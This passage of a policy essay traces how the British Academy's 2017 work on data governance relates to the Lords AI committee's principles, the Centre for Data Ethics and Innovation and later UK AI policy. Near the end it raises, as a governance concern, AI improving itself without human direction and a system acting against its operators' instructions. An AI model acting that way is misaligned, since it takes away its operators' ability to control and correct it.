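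These lists overlap only partly with what a humanities degree teaches. Both the lists and Evans's statement include creativity. But nurses and electricians use several of the other listed skills more than most historians do, and learn them outside humanities degrees.

### Now that AI can write

Wilson wrote in 2018 that AI was good at taking over "any process which is rules-based". That description suggested little risk to graduates who could read documents and write clear reports about them, but language models now do this kind of work quickly and well. Employers have traditionally given much of it to junior staff, many of whom studied the subjects the Academy represents.

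The Academy's defenders can reply that fluent text is of little use unless somebody can tell whether it is true, fair and relevant. People who have spent three years analysing arguments and sources should be good at that. But a firm may need far fewer people to check reports than it once needed to write them. People also learn to judge reports partly by writing bad ones early in their careers. If employers stop hiring beginners, humanities graduates may be suited to senior work but have no way to reach it.

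At the Business and Trade Committee's April 2026 hearing, Hall said that AI was not moving as fast as the companies claimed, "even on jobs". This was an experienced observer's judgement, given without hiring figures, and the models have improved considerably since. Lawrence told the same MPs that Britain's current education would not be quite what the country needs in 20 years, and wanted more support for people already in work.

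Testing Evans's claim properly would require British hiring and pay data, separated by degree subject and experience. Evidence that employers had cut recruitment of humanities graduates more than that of others in the jobs where AI does most of the writing would weaken the claim. It would gain some support if humanities graduates fared better than computer scientists, even if overall graduate hiring fell. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy or higher employment costs, which can affect beginners in much the same way.

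The Academy has meanwhile widened its work on skills beyond degrees. In November 2024 it held a roundtable with Skills England, the government body that identifies the skills the English economy needs (British Academy, 2025). Officials and scholars discussed what earlier changes in technology can teach about training and which policies the country should adopt as AI spreads. The Academy also funds researchers who work with Skills England on AI skills.

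## What Parliament and government did with these arguments

In the first 309 paragraphs of the Lords report, which cover data, industry, work, education and health, the committee named the British Academy three times and never cited AIC0213. It still reached several of the conclusions that the Academies had reached in 2017, and the government created a body much like the one they had proposed. Because many other people were saying similar things, it is hard to tell whether the Academies influenced the committee and the government or only agreed with them.

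### How the committee used the Academy's work

Paragraph 35 summarises the joint report, one of five recent publications that the committee had tried to build on. The paragraph mentions the proposed stewardship body and explains that data governance matters to AI because AI both uses and produces data.

In paragraph 79, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence saw an "urgent need for conceptual clarity" about data. Experts were still debating how to value data and whether to treat them as property. A footnote on this debate cites the joint report again, along with a study by two engineering bodies and Charles Bean's review of economic statistics. This is the clearest trace of the Academies' argument that concepts such as ownership were under strain.

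But witnesses had made the same argument. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute gave the example of a phone call, which produces data about both callers and the companies that connect them, so none of them can easily own it. After hearing from several experts, the committee decided to write about "data control" instead of ownership.

The third mention, in paragraph 180, lists the Academy among five organisations that endorse applicants for "exceptional talent" visas. It is unrelated to the Academy's arguments.

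The committee did cite written evidence from the other three national academies: the Royal Society on public attitudes and start-ups, the Royal Academy of Engineering on skills, and the Academy of Medical Sciences on health care. It also cited Koene's distinction between bias that an algorithm's task requires, such as giving frail patients priority, and unnecessary bias.

Much of this evidence was specific. The Royal Society, for example, explained that a machine learning company founded by academics may have no patents to license, only the founders' know-how, so the usual terms for university spin-outs suit it poorly. If the Academy's submission mostly restated the joint report, which members already had, they may have found little new in it. This is a guess, and members can also be influenced by an argument without citing it.

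### The five principles

The committee proposed five principles as the basis for a shared ethical framework for AI. They overlap with the Academies' principles to different degrees:

| The committee's principle | The Academies' nearest position |
|---|---|
| Develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity | Very close to human flourishing, their overarching principle |
| Make AI intelligible and fair | Partly shared: they wanted openness about trade-offs and protection from discrimination |
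| Do not use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities | Close to their principle on individual and collective rights and interests |
| Give all citizens the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI | Not among the joint report's principles, but close to the Academy's views on skills |
| Never give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people | Not among the joint report's principles |

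Evans's comparison of these principles with the joint report is fair, but almost anyone writing about AI ethics would endorse the common good. The reference to communities is a little more distinctive, because data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, and the Academies had also wanted to protect collective interests.

The committee's idea of intelligibility is more demanding than the Academies' idea of transparency. The committee thought nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks. A hospital that consulted its patients openly before buying an unexplainable diagnostic system could satisfy the Academies' principle on trade-offs but would fail the committee's test.

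The committee's test might rule out a more accurate system because it cannot be explained. The committee accepted this for safety-critical uses, where it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI even if it was less accurate. That choice could harm a patient whose tumour only the less transparent system would have found.

### Data, education and retraining

On data, the committee largely shared the Academies' view that the people affected should have a say. The government planned to set up data trusts to help organisations share data, but the committee objected that people whose data were in a trust would have no way to influence it. The committee recommended representing them through regular consultation, personal data representatives or other means. It cited University College London and two other respondents, Toby Phillips and Maciej Kuziemski, for the idea of trusts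 that people choose to join and help to govern.

The committee went further than the Academies on deals between public bodies and companies. DeepMind had given the Royal Free five years' free use of its app in exchange for testing it. Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, saw this as an example of public bodies lacking the competence to negotiate such deals and giving away valuable data. The committee wanted the NHS to recoup the value of its data under a published national framework. It also wanted the ICO to have the power to review significant agreements while public bodies were still considering them, which would have allowed it to examine the Royal Free's terms before the trust handed over any records.

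The recommendation on schools was closest to the Academy's own interests. The committee warned the government not to expand computing "at the expense of arts and humanities subjects". It drew this concern partly from Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia and the technologist Jerry Fishenden. The committee also wanted to restore the social and ethical material that ministers had left out of the computing curriculum. Miles Berry, who had helped to design the curriculum, said the draft had gone "much further" on personal morality.

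The committee drew on Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge for the view that AI needs scholars from many disciplines. Wachter said that philosophers, social scientists, legal theorists and political scientists had long studied prejudice, and that developers would miss important issues without them. The Academy made the same case, but if so many others were also making it, the committee might well have reached the same conclusion without the Academy.

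The committee supported the government's new National Retraining Scheme, which had an initial £64 million for digital and construction skills, and asked industry to match the public money. Susskind doubted that retraining could do so much, because few redundant lorry drivers have the education to become software engineers. The Academies' review of AI and work also recommended retraining, but it came out too late to influence the committee. In 2020 the government merged the scheme into a broader skills fund.

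### Why the committee did not want an AI law

The committee thought AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage". It preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators in each sector, provided they had enough money and power, and thought its principles could support regulation later if necessary. The Academies' preference for an advisory body fits this approach, but again others had taken similar positions. The Royal Society's 2017 report on machine learning had favoured regulation by sector, and a House of Commons committee had concluded in 2016 that it was too soon for specific rules.

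The case for regulating by sector was good when most AI was narrow. A medical regulator knows what a safe diagnostic tool should do, and a financial regulator knows how lenders can mistreat customers. A new AI regulator would have had to learn both subjects. The case is weaker for general-purpose models, because the same model may advise both patients and borrowers. Each regulator can supervise the use in its own sector, but none is clearly responsible for how the developer trained and tested the model. The Academies' worry about gaps between regulators therefore looks more justified now than their reluctance to give the new body any powers.

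### From stewardship body to government unit

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in November 2017, five months after the joint report. The Lords committee traced the centre to two sources, one of which was the report's proposal for a stewardship body. Although this was the Academy's most successful idea, the committee credited it to the Royal Society alone.

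The other source was older than the joint report. In May 2017 the Conservative manifesto had promised an expert commission on data use and ethics to advise regulators and Parliament. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had recommended a standing commission on AI to examine its implications and establish principles. The Academies' project was running by January 2017, so the Academies may have influenced ministers before the manifesto appeared, but the dates are not evidence that the centre was their idea.

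The British Academy and Royal Society had a better chance to influence the design of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When the government consulted on the centre in 2018, it proposed three kinds of activity: analysing and anticipating, agreeing and articulating best practice, and advising on the need for action. The academies replied that these mirrored the "ABC" of functions in their joint report. The first two did, but the report's third function was to "clarify, enforce and remedy", and the government replaced enforcement and remedies with advice. The academies had wanted the new body to check that someone was enforcing rules and providing remedies.

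The Academies' main criticism was that the government had given too little prominence to public dialogue. They wanted the centre to find out what people thought, and warned ministers not to underestimate what this would cost. For its first projects, they suggested working with:

- insurers, on how to adopt AI ethically;
- consumer bodies, on data rights and "ownership";
- media regulators, on the reliability of digital content.

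The last suggestion looks far-sighted now that anyone can generate a convincing video.

The Academies supported giving the centre a statutory basis after a few years of experience. They thought the prospect of a statute would affect how other organisations treated the centre from the beginning. As a precedent for a possible legal duty on regulators to consult the centre, they pointed to the Digital Economy Act 2017, which requires certain bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before changing how they collect data.

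Parliament never passed the statute, and the centre operated inside a government department with a board of outside advisers. It ran surveys of public attitudes to data and AI, which met part of the Academies' request, and reviewed bias in algorithmic decisions. The government closed the board in 2023. In February 2024 it renamed the centre, by then a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

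The centre was close to decision-making, as the Academies had wanted, but it was neither independent of government nor durable. A statute would not have guaranteed either, since Parliament could have repealed it, but ministers would have had to defend the repeal in public. In hindsight, the Academies seem to have been wrong to accept a trial period without legal protection. Once the prospect of a statute faded, other organisations had less reason to take the centre seriously.

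The new name also settled, at least in its wording, a tension that the Academies had pointed out in 2018. "Ethics and innovation" gave the two aims equal weight, while "responsible adoption" implies that organisations will adopt the technology and that the only open question is how.

### Principles without a law

The government replied to the Lords report in June 2018 but did not write the committee's five principles into law. Many companies and public bodies had written their own ethical codes by December 2020, when the House of Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The Liaison Committee argued that the government should stop deciding what the ethics of AI were and work on getting developers to apply them. It called for the CDEI to publish national standards and for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy. It also criticised the government's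 slow progress on digital skills.

Two of the Academies' concerns reappeared in the Liaison Committee's follow-up. The committee said the government had to explain how organisations used people's data, because the public could no longer be expected to learn about AI and data passively. It also wanted regulators to identify gaps in their own sectors and receive training in AI, but it still opposed a single set of rules for all uses of AI.

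Peers debated the original report seven months after its publication. They debated the follow-up on 25 May 2022, about 17 months after its publication, in Grand Committee rather than the main chamber. Opening that debate, Lord Clement-Jones remarked on the pace of AI development throughout both inquiries and since (House of Lords, 2022).

The British Academy discussed AI governance and regulation at a roundtable with the government's Office for AI (British Academy, 2022). In March 2023, the government published a white paper with five principles of its own: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. The government again relied on existing regulators. It planned to monitor risks and look for gaps in regulation itself, although the Academies had wanted an independent body to oversee these tasks.

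In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Lords committee had recommended in 2018 that a global summit establish norms for AI, but this one concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), officials and scholars from the SHAPE disciplines met privately to discuss some of what the summit left out. The summary of their meeting notes that public bodies will need enough expertise to use AI well, particularly when they buy it from outside suppliers, and the Royal Free case had shown the same need eight years earlier.

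An invitation to a roundtable shows that officials thought the Academy worth hearing, which AIC0213 does not show. Without a change in policy, though, the invitation is not enough to show that the Academy influenced them.

### Human control in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a debate on the impact of AI on human relationships and society, recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The subject fits the Academies' idea of flourishing, but in 2017 they were writing about what organisations do with people's data. They did not consider what happens when people confide in a machine or prefer its company. Those people could become lonelier even if the provider handled every conversation lawfully and securely.

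Calls for an AI law have also grown. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the committee that thought such a law premature, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI Authority, but neither became law. The authority would have looked for gaps between regulators, aligned their approaches and watched for new risks. Its role would have been similar to that of the stewardship body, but with the statutory basis that the CDEI never received.

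In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

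Disclosure and independent checks would have been familiar to the Academies, but human control is a newer problem. In their principles, the Academies assumed that a person or organisation decides how to use data and can answer for the decision. If an AI system acts against its operators' instructions, consulting the public about those instructions does not help. The Lords committee came closer to addressing this problem in its fifth principle, although it was thinking mainly of narrow systems and had devoted part of its report to autonomous weapons.

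Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, six years after the Liaison Committee recommended one. The committee will be closer to decisions than the CDEI was, but a committee of ministers cannot provide the independent scrutiny the Academies asked for. A patient or worker harmed by an AI system will probably be unable to rely on the compact in a British court unless Parliament also legislates.
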